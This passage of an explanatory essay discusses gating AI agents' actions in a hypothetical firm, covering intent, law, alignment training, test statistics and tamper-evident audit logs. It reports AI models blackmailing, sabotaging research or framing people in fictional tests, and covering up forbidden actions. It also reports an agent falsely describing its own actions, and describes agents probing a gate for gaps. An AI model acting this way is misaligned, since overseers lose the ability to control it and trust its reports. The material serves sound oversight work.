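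Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. They told the model to make a user say "banana", and when the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It gave no hint if the user had already mentioned a banana, but still hinted if the user had mentioned an apple. Under the definition, the model therefore intended the user to say "banana".

Another test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied mechanically, the definition of intent implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Adding a sentence to guarantee an outcome also changes the prompt in other ways.

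A firm that compared its assistants this way would need many runs with and without the courier's message, as in tests for non-interference. The comparison would show what an assistant tends to pursue, which is only indirect evidence of why it sent a particular email.

### The case for ignoring intent

Since intent is so hard to establish, it would be convenient if a firm could do without it. There is a simple argument that it can:

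1. Rules concern effects, such as who receives money or data.
2. Every forbidden effect requires a forbidden action.
3. The gate stops every forbidden action.

Therefore, no forbidden effect occurs, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. This argument is valid and does not depend on how the model works inside. It holds completely for rule A, the daily limit. Harlow Print cannot receive more than €500 in a day, whether the assistant is settling an invoice or trying to empty the account.

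The third premise holds for rules that a gate can enforce, as long as no action can bypass the gate. The first two premises are less certain.

### Duties that depend on purpose

Rule E is a counterexample to the first premise because it restricts what the data may be used for. A firm can still limit the ways an assistant might break it. For example, the gate could let the assistant read a customer's record only while that customer has an open order. The sales assistant could no longer search last year's customers for likely buyers, but it could still email Ana, because she has an open order. The firm could also require the assistant to declare a purpose with each query and have the gate refuse any purpose not on an approved list, but the sales assistant would pass this check by declaring "delivery".

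O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, accept that most legal duties involve some mental state. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, distinguishes between people who act purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. One of the Code's offenses is making a false or misleading written statement "for the purpose of obtaining property".

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could comply with this law, without anyone settling whether it has purposes, by avoiding all false or misleading statements when attempting to obtain someone else's property. They call this rule "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to separate it from the human offense. They argue that, for policy, whether agents make harmful false statements matters more than whether they are morally culpable.

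This brings the offense closer to something a gate could check, but "attempting to obtain" still describes a purpose. A programmer would have to replace it with something observable, such as any message that requests payment. A judge would then have to estimate whether the message is misleading, and would sometimes be wrong. An honest mistake in an invoice would also count as a violation. It is reasonable to block a message for such a mistake, though it would be harsh to prosecute a human clerk for one.

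Other duties are harder to rewrite. Under the law of agency, an agent must act loyally for the benefit of its principal, the person it represents. Suppose the firm lets its assistant order paper from either Harlow or Oakes, which charge the same. The assistant might choose Harlow because it delivers faster, or because the assistant's developer earns a commission on Harlow's sales. The order is permitted either way. The firm could require the faster supplier whenever prices are equal, but that would settle only one of the many choices it has delegated.

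### Harmless steps, harmful results

The second premise fails if permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the firm lets Harlow receive sales totals but no personal data. On Monday, the assistant tells Harlow that the 20 customers in Porto spent €8,400 last month. On Tuesday, it adds that the 19 of them without an open complaint spent €8,150. Harlow knows that Ana is the customer with the open complaint, so it can subtract one total from the other to learn that she spent €250, which neither total reveals by itself.

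Judging each action in light of earlier ones can rescue the premise. Tuesday's email is then forbidden because of Monday's, and a gate with a record of the totals already sent could block it, much as the counter for rule A catches split payments. But this works only for combinations the rule writer has anticipated. Here the rule writer would also need to know what Harlow has learned from other sources.

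A sound gate for a complete rule gives the same protection whatever the agent's intent, but if the rule is incomplete, intent can greatly affect how much harm gets through. An agent with ordinary aims reaches a harmful combination of permitted actions only by accident. If that happens in one episode in 100,000, a firm that runs 10,000 episodes a month can expect it about once every ten months. An agent that pursues the forbidden result will look for a gap, and it learns from each refusal which routes the gate blocks. Once it finds a gap, it could use it in every episode.

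Harmful omissions are another exception. Suppose the assistant reads a message from Harlow warning that criminals have sent out invoices with false bank details. It doesn't tell the manager, who pays one of the fake invoices through the bank's website. The gate can't prevent this because the assistant makes no forbidden call.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count doing nothing as one of the available actions, so they can measure blame for it. Their degree of blameworthiness for a bad outcome, comparing the chosen action $a$ with an alternative $a'$, is

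$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the outcome is under $a$ than under $a'$ (zero if it is no more likely), and $c$ is the cost of each action to the agent. The larger $N$ is, the less these costs matter as an excuse. Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of losing the money if the assistant stays silent and a 10% chance if it gives a warning, so $\delta$ is 0.8. If a warning costs 1, silence costs nothing and $N$ is 10, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The measure leaves out intent, so the result is the same whether the assistant overlooked the message's importance or deliberately withheld the message.

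A firm can deal with omissions it foresees. A program could forward every message about bank details to the manager, just as a fallback can answer overdue refund requests under rule D. But no program can carry out a general duty to mention anything important, because somebody has to recognize what is important.

### Legal standards for agents without clear intentions

If liability depends on intent, and an AI agent has none in the human sense, a firm might escape liability by replacing an employee with an agent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes to close this gap with objective standards, which assess conduct and risk regardless of the agent's intent. Ayres and Balkin hold that the people who design, deploy and use an AI program are responsible, and that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because an AI agent has replaced a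 human one.

If an invoice was misleading, a court applying such a standard could ask what precautions the firm took, and a well-designed gate would be good evidence of care. Rule E would then mostly concern people. If the manager had given the assistant a sales target along with access to order records, that would be considerable evidence about the firm's purpose, whatever one thinks about the assistant's.

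O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties on AI agents themselves, whether or not it also recognizes them as legal persons. They also want the law to require developers, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, to design agents that refuse illegal orders. They answer the objection that software is merely a tool by imagining a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

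O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal relies on the model's own reading of the law. They point out that current models can reason about statutes as written, whereas earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. An agent that understands a law could apply it to cases no programmer foresaw, including cases that depend on purpose. But this is soft enforcement, since a model that can interpret a law correctly may still break it.

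Where a law does require intent, they suggest inferring it much as courts do for people and companies, from evidence that could include the agent's instructions, how its developer trained it, its written reasoning and studies of its internal computations. They are not confident that any one method is best. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and argues that the law can do this without making the AI a legal person. Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of intent, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

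Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that research on AI alignment undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance a lasting part of a model. Whether developers can do this is partly an empirical question.

### How far trained values carry over

Alignment training tries to change what a model pursues, so that it behaves well in situations its developers never listed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this at Anthropic, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes done such things. The paper concluded that the main reason was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and it did not carry over to agents that use them.

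The table gives average rates of misbehavior across the three kinds of dilemma, for versions of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About 30 million tokens of the same kind, with responses that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind, with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
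| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Examples of good behavior had little effect without the reasons for it. The advice data is the most interesting case because it looked nothing like the tests. The user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice, without using any tools. This data also produced the best overall score for misbehavior on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why.

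In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reliable, because it reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on the separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, the CoinRun agent behaved correctly on the levels it had trained on, but the goal it had learned was wrong elsewhere. More varied training helped in both cases.

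*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further evidence that training can carry over. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

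Lindsey is less encouraging, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize well and others badly. But their experiments used older models, and they warn that they cannot rule out harmful behavior their tests would miss. Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what a firm can expect from current models.

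None of these experiments tested anything like rule E. Refusing to blackmail an engineer is very different from declining to use a delivery record to win another order, because many people would not recognize that use of the record as wrong.

### Gates, trained values or both

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options. Training controls motivations, and a gate controls options.

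The case for relying on gates is that their guarantees hold whatever the model pursues. The guarantees also survive a model update, and an outsider can examine them. This case applies even if current models are well aligned. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. A firm that trusts today's model because of its record would need new evidence to trust the next one.

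The case for relying on trained values is that nobody can write every rule in advance. An agent with good values would warn the manager about the false invoices, choose the better supplier and notice that two totals, each harmless alone, together reveal Ana's spending. A gate cannot make an agent do the first two, and it can prevent the disclosure only if somebody has foreseen it. Good values also reduce how often the gate has to refuse an action, which helps because agents often handle refusals badly.

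Neither argument is a reason to use only gates or only trained values. A daily limit should have a gate, because an exact check exists and is easy to run. Loyalty and rule E need trained values, along with narrow access that limits the damage if the values fail. Combining the two protects less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in one episode in 1,000, and the gate misses one such proposal in 100. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 episodes. But if the harmful proposals come from an agent that searches for gaps, the gate may miss most of them, and the rate could approach one in 1,000.

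The proposals a gate refuses can also provide evidence about intent. Suppose two assistants each finish an episode with one €300 payment to Harlow. One proposed that payment immediately. The other first proposed €400, then the same amount under a slightly different supplier name, then a payment by company card, and the gate refused all three. Their traces are identical because a trace contains only actions that took effect. The second assistant may simply have been trying to settle a €400 invoice. The firm can test this by running the assistant again with the invoice already paid and checking whether it still tries to send Harlow money.

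## What test results can show about a system that varies

A firm that has put a gate around its assistant may want to claim both that the gate applies its rule correctly and that the whole system (model, tools, gate and judge) rarely breaks that rule.

The gate is a short deterministic program, so the firm can settle the claim about it by proof or, for a simple rule, by testing every case. Rule A sets a limit of €500 per recipient per day. In whole euros, the counter has 501 possible values, and so does the proposed amount if the code treats all amounts above €500 alike. A computer can check all 251,001 combinations in about a second. In cents, there are 2.5 billion combinations, which take about two hours at three microseconds each. One test per case is enough because the gate always makes the same decision on the same input.

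The claim about the whole system is statistical because nobody can list every email the assistant might read, the assistant may respond differently each time, and a judge can be wrong. Rule C, the ban on sending personal data to unapproved recipients, requires a statistical claim wherever the gate relies on a judge. Rule A requires one only for the facts the gate receives, such as which bank accounts belong to the same supplier.

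### No violations in 300 runs

Suppose the firm runs the assistant $n$ times on independent, realistic tasks and finds no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$ per run, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

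| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Violations per million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The limit does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how plausible the various rates were before the test.

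*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how far a clean record should change such prior beliefs. Let $p$ be an unacceptable rate and $rp$ a lower, acceptable one. A clean record of $n$ runs multiplies the odds in favor of the unacceptable rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean runs halve the odds that it is 1%, and 458 divide them by ten. The paper presents this as good news because AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which is enough for either test. But the number of runs needed grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the failure rate, so the firm needs about a hundred times as many runs to distinguish rates a hundred times lower.

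This arithmetic is impossible if a report gives only a percentage. "0%" could mean none in 20 runs or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' documents and found that even the reported counts measured different things. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each with 30 attempts. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

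### When some runs break the rule

If the firm finds violations in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ runs, it can use the Wilson interval, whose ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With the stricter of the two gates that Ray tested on a live agent, 4 attacks succeeded in 949 episodes, or 0.4%. The interval runs from 0.2% to 1.1%, so the rate at the top is more than five times the rate at the bottom.

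A simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is more common but unreliable for small samples. After a clean record, its interval has zero width, as if the firm had shown the rate to be exactly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions each, with known underlying rates. With few questions, the simple intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as stated.

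### Three hundred runs of thirty tasks

These formulas assume that runs are independent, and runs in agent tests seldom are. Ray's 949 episodes combine the same 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in different ways, so the interval of 0.2% to 1.1% is probably too narrow. Yagubyan's 1,140 traces came from 19 tasks. An agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again, and the second run adds little information about how it handles other tasks.

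Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of questions nobody has seen. When they come in related groups, or clusters, the standard error of the average score becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of scores and $D_c$ adds up how far each score in cluster $c$ lies above or below the overall average. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, these differences accumulate instead of canceling out, and the standard error grows. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one.

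For an agent, each task is a cluster of runs. If every task has $m$ runs and the correlation between two runs of the same task is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a $\rho$ of 0.78 for a Claude Sonnet agent's scores on 87 tasks. Suppose the firm's 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks with ten runs each.

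| Correlation between runs of a task | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.78 | 37 | 8% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because violations may be more or less correlated than task scores. But correlations this high are not unusual. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with 20 runs per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its 10,140 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.47 percentage points, but Li and colleagues calculated it across tasks and got 1.91, about what 610 independent runs would give.

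Repeating the same tasks therefore soon adds little precision. In the Claude Sonnet data, the variance between tasks was 0.143 and the variance between repeats of a task was 0.040. Running each task five times instead of once cuts the variance of a task's average score from 0.183 to 0.151, which reduces the variance of the overall estimate by 17%. Running five times as many tasks once each would reduce it by 80%. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each task and calculating the standard error from those averages. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates such calculations.

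Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. This changes the agent's behavior, so the firm would be testing a system it doesn't use. It can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which triples the variance between questions.

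### All of k runs, or any of them

An average hides whether an agent fails occasionally at everything or always at the same things. The measure pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of a task succeed, separates these cases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it because a customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate of pass@k is

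$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. With five successes in ten runs and $k = 3$, pass@3 is 92%, while pass^3 is only 8%.

Suppose one agent always completes half of its tasks and never the others, and another completes every task half the time. Both succeed in 50% of single runs. The first agent's pass^3, the average chance of completing a task in all three of three runs, is 50%, while the second's is 12.5%. A firm could give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but the second has no tasks it completes reliably.

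Li and colleagues tested a real pair of this kind. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs and Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in 57.4%. Astra completed 46.9% of tasks in all 20 runs, but Kimi-K3 completed only 17.6%. Kimi-K3 also completed 93.9% of tasks at least once, so a report of pass@20 alone would make it look excellent. Pass@$k$ can mislead at smaller values of $k$ too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one of three attempts on 54% of one group of analytical tasks, but in all three on only 31%.

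For dangerous behavior, the right measure is often whether at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. An attacker who can try 30 times needs only one success, so it makes sense to give each task 30 attempts and count results by task, as Anthropic did. But if no attack succeeds on 40 such tasks, the sample size is 40 tasks, not 1,200 attempts.

An agent can complete a task without complying with the rules. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get full marks in their benchmark even if it broke the policy by returning an order without the customer's confirmation. A compliant agent can also lose marks because of errors in the scoring. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the scoring key. Agents scored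 higher on the corrected set.

A low violation rate can also be misleading if the agent does less. In the *NOMOS* tests, the airline agent made only a third as many changes to the database with the gate as without it. Dantas and colleagues therefore favor measuring the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. This measure, the safe success rate, is zero for an agent that refuses everything.

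### Rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years.

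Repairing the software after each failure and projecting the improvement forward does not help. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell steadily as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The projection also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data. A firm that rewrites its assistant's prompt after each violation has the same problem.

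*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

An office assistant is easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 16 days. A firm can also save time by running many simulated episodes at once. If each episode takes two minutes and the firm runs 1,000 in parallel, three million episodes take about 100 hours. If the episodes are independent and all finish without a violation, they put an upper bound of one in a million on the violation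 rate.

The harder part is getting three million different tasks that resemble real use, because repeating a few hundred would not give the same assurance. Somebody also has to check whether each episode broke the rule, which for rule C means reading the emails. The firm cannot leave this to the judge in the gate, because any leak that got past the judge once would get past it again during scoring, and the record would be clean however many leaks there were.

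### What a verified gate adds

Butler and Finelli concluded that confidence in very low failure rates must come from extrapolation or from reasoning that does not depend on experiments. A proof is reasoning of this kind. For rule A, a proof that the gate never allows a payment over the limit covers every possible stream of proposals, including those too rare to appear in any test. The firm can then focus its tests on what the proof assumes, such as the list of suppliers' accounts.

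This works only if the system's design keeps the proof manageable. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, and that reliability analysis requires few parts that interact in simple ways. A small gate between the model and the bank is such a design because the proof does not have to cover the model.

Rule C requires both proof and tests. Suppose the firm has the following evidence about its assistant, which proposes at most one email per episode.

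- A proof establishes that the gate never sends an email to an unapproved recipient unless the judge has cleared it.
- The assistant proposed an email that broke rule C in 10 of 2,000 independent test episodes. The Wilson upper limit is 0.9%.
- The judge missed 6 of 300 emails containing personal data that employees had written. The upper limit is 4.3%.
- An audit of 3,000 other independent episodes found no email to an address that was on the approved list by mistake. The upper limit is 0.1%.

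A violation can happen in three ways, and its probability is at most the sum of theirs.

| How a violation happens | Limit if the judge does as well as in its test | Limit if it misses all of this assistant's violations |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's code is wrong | 0 | 0 |
| The judge misses personal data | 0.9% × 4.3% = 0.04% | 0.9% |
| The approved list is wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.14% | 1.0% |

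Each limit has a small chance of being too low, so the totals have a confidence of about 90% instead of 95%.

The two totals differ by a factor of seven because of one step, multiplying 0.9% by 4.3%. That step is valid only if the judge misses violations in the assistant's emails no more often than it did in its own test. If the assistant's violations mostly involve Portuguese tax numbers, which the judge doesn't recognize, the judge may miss nearly all of them.

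Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in a method that runs three separately written versions of a program and takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions and their failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion. With one execution per second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more failures coincided than independence would predict.

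Testing for independence is no easier than testing for rare failures. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often, a test lasting 100 years would probably not include a joint failure.

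The zero in the table does not have this problem, because an error that the gate's code cannot make cannot coincide with another error. For the other two rows, the firm can avoid the multiplication by testing the whole system. If employees had also read every email in the 3,000 audited episodes and found no personal data sent to an unapproved recipient, the violation rate would be at most 0.1%, with no assumption about how errors combine. Tests of the parts still help the firm find which one to improve.

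### When results expire

A test result describes one version of a system under certain conditions. A proof about the gate can still hold after a change that makes the test results out of date.

| Change | Proof about the gate | Test results for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Still holds | The firm has to repeat them |
| New tool | Holds if the tool's actions also go through the gate and the rule covers them | The firm has to repeat them with the new tool |
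| Different users or tasks | Still holds | They describe the old mix of requests |
| An attacker who adapts | Still holds for facts the attacker cannot alter | They do not limit the attacker's success rate |
| New rule or gate code | The firm has to redo it | The firm has to repeat them |

When the firm updates to a better model, it cannot assume the new one is more reliable in every respect. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, but overall reliability improved only slightly. That measure included consistency across runs and tolerance of reworded requests. Many models handled tool failures and changed data formats well but did worse when someone rephrased the task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, since databases and tool formats also change after an agent goes into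 use.

A firm with 10,000 episodes a month can keep gathering evidence from real use. If employees check 300 randomly chosen episodes each month and find no violations, the upper 95% confidence limit on that month's violation rate is about 1%. The monthly samples also reflect changes in how customers write. But these checks find violations only after they happen, so the firm still needs to test updates before they go live.

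The limit of $3/n$ applies to requests drawn at random from some population, but an attacker chooses requests deliberately. A particular hidden instruction might appear in one ordinary email in a billion, so 3,000 test runs will almost certainly not include it. Yet an attacker who discovers that it works can put it in every email they send. Tests by people trying to break the system can find such weaknesses, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the next attacker will fail.

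### What to report about a gate

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms separately report how often an agent obeys the rules and how often it attempts a prohibited action and is blocked. It advises against combining such measures into one score. It also recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, because a firm that sets them afterward can choose values it has already met.

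Ray proposes a minimum standard for reports on gates. They should state:

- the language in which the rules are written, the outside facts the gate relies on and the data it trusts;
- the miss rate and false-block rate at the setting in use;
- whether the agent can tell that the gate has blocked an action, with paired runs that could reveal changes in its behavior;
- for any statistical certificate, which examples the firm used for calibration, why future cases should resemble them, and how much an attacker could raise the miss rate.

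The error rates matter because developers often summarize a judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation higher than a random compliant case, and a judge with a respectable AUC can still make many errors. Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.81, but it blocked most compliant instructions when Ray calibrated it to miss 10% of violations.

Ray's standard does not require reporting the number of separate tasks, the model version or the test date. A reader needs all three to know how precise the results are and whether they still apply. For rule C, the firm in the example above would report that its judge missed 6 of 300 violating emails, and the share of harmless emails the judge stopped. The firm would name the model version and describe how the assistant behaved on the same tasks with and without the gate. It would also have to disclose that employees wrote the 300 emails and that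 it has no proven limit on what an attacker could do.

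## Records of individual decisions and what the law requires

Test results show how often an agent breaks a rule, but a supplier, an auditor or a court may ask about a single payment or refusal, and the firm has to answer from its records. If a gate enforces the rule, the firm can do this even if the model would never produce the same output again.

### Reproducing, replaying and reconstructing

Suppose Harlow Print complains that the assistant did not pay its €400 invoice on November 30. To reproduce the assistant's output, the firm would need the original model version, a server whose rounding does not depend on other customers' requests, and every email and search result exactly as it was. If the provider has retired the model, the firm cannot reproduce the output.

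The firm replays the run without calling the model. It feeds the model's recorded outputs through the application's ordinary code and uses recorded tool results instead of live ones, so the bank doesn't receive a second transfer. Engineers could find a bug this way, such as one that changed €400 to €4,000 before the amount reached the gate. The record must be complete, because one missing tool result or clock reading can make the code take a different branch.

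To reconstruct the decision, the firm reruns only the gate's check. Write $G_v$ for version $v$ of the gate, $a$ for the proposed action, $s$ for the state the gate consulted and $b$ for any facts it received from outside. The recorded verdict should equal

$$G_v(a, s, b)$$

The gate is deterministic, so anyone with the code for version $v$ and the three recorded inputs can calculate the verdict. The inputs do not include the model's reasons for proposing $a$. In Harlow's case the calculation is 200 + 400 > 500, which an auditor can do by hand.

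Mandl and colleagues take the same view of their exit check. An auditor has to be able to trace why a result took effect, but doesn't need to repeat the model's execution token by token to do so. The result can still be traced this way if a judge supplied one of the facts in $b$. The judge might give the email a different score today, but the gate's decision follows from the score the judge gave at the time.

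A reconstruction shows why the gate refused the payment, but not why the assistant proposed €400. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's law on AI, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action. This matters little for rule A, the daily limit, but a great deal for rule E, which allows customer data to be used only for the purpose the firm collected it for.

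### A record of one blocked payment

Mandl and colleagues propose a template for such records, which they call a run artifact:

$$R = (s^-, \tau, g, s^+)$$

Here $s^-$ is the state before the run, $\tau$ the path the agent took, $g$ the results of the checks and $s^+$ the accepted state afterward. The artifact also includes the conditions in force and the configuration of the model and tools. The definition covers only accepted runs, so the firm has to adapt it for refusals, where $s^+$ is the unchanged state. The firm also needs one record for each proposal, since an episode can contain several verdicts. A record for Harlow's invoice might look like this.

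| Part of the artifact | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| State before, $s^-$ | Date and time | November 30, 2026, 10:14:07, from the gate's clock |
| | Paid to Harlow Print today | €200 (ledger entry 8841) |
| Path, $\tau$ | Request | "Pay the Harlow invoice", from the manager, episode 2093 |
| | Earlier actions | One mailbox search, with its result |
| | Proposed action | Transfer €400 to the account ending in 4471 |
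| Check results, $g$ | Rule | Rule A, version 7: at most €500 per supplier per day |
| | Predicate | Account belongs to Harlow Print: yes (supplier list, version 31) |
| | Test | 200 + 400 ≤ 500: false |
| | Verdict | Block; reason returned to the agent |
| State after, $s^+$ | Paid to Harlow Print today | €200 |
| Configuration | Model | Claude Haiku 5.5, instructions version 12, default sampling |
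| | Software | Transfer tool version 3, gate version 18 |

The verdict does not depend on the model version, but the firm can use the version entry to check whether blocked proposals became more frequent after an update and to find out which test results apply to this episode.

The gate should write the record itself, because an agent's account of its own actions can be false, as it was in the Replit incident. Mandl and colleagues similarly recommend evidence that someone can generate or check independently of the model.

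### Gaps in the evidence

If the record is genuine, it proves that the gate received this proposal and that, given a total of €200, version 7 of the rule required a refusal. Violations can still occur even when the set of such records is complete.

Some payments may never reach the gate. If somebody pays Harlow with a company card, the log has no entry for it. The firm can look for payments that bypassed the gate by comparing the log with its bank statements. If the bank lists 412 transfers for November and the log has 409 completed ones, three transfers bypassed the gate. For emails, the firm can compare the log with the mail server's log.

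The rule may also be wrong. If management set the limit at €300 and a programmer typed 500, every verdict would follow correctly from the wrong rule. Because the records contain the inputs, the firm can run a corrected gate over them and list the payments the original gate should have refused. This list is reliable only up to the first verdict that changes, because after a refusal the agent would have proposed something else and the day's total would have been different.

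A wrong input has a similar effect. If the ledger omits €400 that an employee paid through the bank's website, a reconstruction uses the same incomplete total and confirms the same verdict. If the record names the source of each input, as the sample does with a ledger entry and a list version, an auditor can at least compare the ledger entry with the bank's figures.

For rule C, which bans sending personal data to unapproved recipients, the record might contain the entry "personal data: no, score 0.12". The entry proves that the judge gave that score, but only someone who reads the email can tell whether the score was right. Mandl and colleagues leave open under what conditions a check by a second model can reliably limit the effects of the first model's variation.

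### Logs that reveal tampering

The firm might also alter its records after a dispute begins. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function $H$, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. Each new record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Suppose the log has 1,000 records and somebody changes record 412 from "allow" to "block". This changes $h_{412}$, and therefore every later fingerprint up to $h_{1000}$. An auditor who received $h_{1000}$ before the change can recalculate the chain and find that the result no longer matches the value they received.

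The protection depends on someone outside the firm holding a recent fingerprint. Otherwise, the firm could change a record and recalculate the whole chain, or delete the latest records, without anyone noticing. The method also can't detect a record that was false when the gate wrote it, or an action the gate never recorded.

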